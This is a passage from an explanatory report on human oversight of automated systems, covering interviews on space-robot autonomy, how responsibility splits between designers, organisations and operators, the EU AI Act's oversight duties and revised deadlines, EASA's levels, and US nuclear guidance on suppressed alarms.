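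But some organisations give people a role for reasons other than catching mistakes. Smith, Mott and Williams (2024), in *Perspectives on Level of Autonomy Decisions in Space Robotics*, interviewed five people who work on space robots. One described a company that let people abort an operation to increase trust in the system, although an abort at the wrong time could add to the risk. Another had included more human involvement so that astronauts would feel part of a long mission, and admitted that "we didn't really need humans there". Five interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that an investigator should ask why an operator was there before treating that person as a failed safeguard.

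A fair division of responsibility would depend on what each party could have known and changed. In the slow leak example, the engineers could have tested their rule with a falling pressure and displayed the rule's limits. The organisation could have chosen Level 4 instead of Level 5, paid for audits and included hidden faults in the controller's training. The controller should answer for ignoring a chart that showed the drop, or a call from a colleague who had noticed it. If she had no such sign, or no time to follow it up, most of the responsibility belongs to the people who decided what she would see.

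### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places the main duties on companies and other organisations. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard the output or stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

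Article 14 does not expressly require a system to show what it left out. A provider might argue that a filtered display complies if it comes with a warning about automation bias. Bahner's experiment is evidence against relying on a warning alone. A regulator could reasonably decide that nobody can effectively oversee a filter without some access to what it removed.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

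| High-risk AI systems | Original date in the 2024 Act | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products covered by listed safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market before these dates are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a military intelligence analyst's filter.

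Aircraft come under separate aviation law, which the Omnibus also amended, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into levels by how much authority people keep. The lowest level covers assistance to people, starting with support for acquiring and analysing information. If the pilot still makes every decision, a filter could therefore be at the lowest level of EASA's scale and at Level 5 or 6 of NASA's. A low EASA level does not guarantee that the pilot can see all the data.

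US nuclear guidance deals with omissions more directly. NUREG-0700, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff use to review control-room designs, advises designers to remove an alarm completely only if it has no operational significance, and to let operators call up alarms that the computer merely suppresses. This is guidance for reviewers, so a plant may justify a different design. The approach also depends on someone deciding correctly, in advance, which alarms will never matter.
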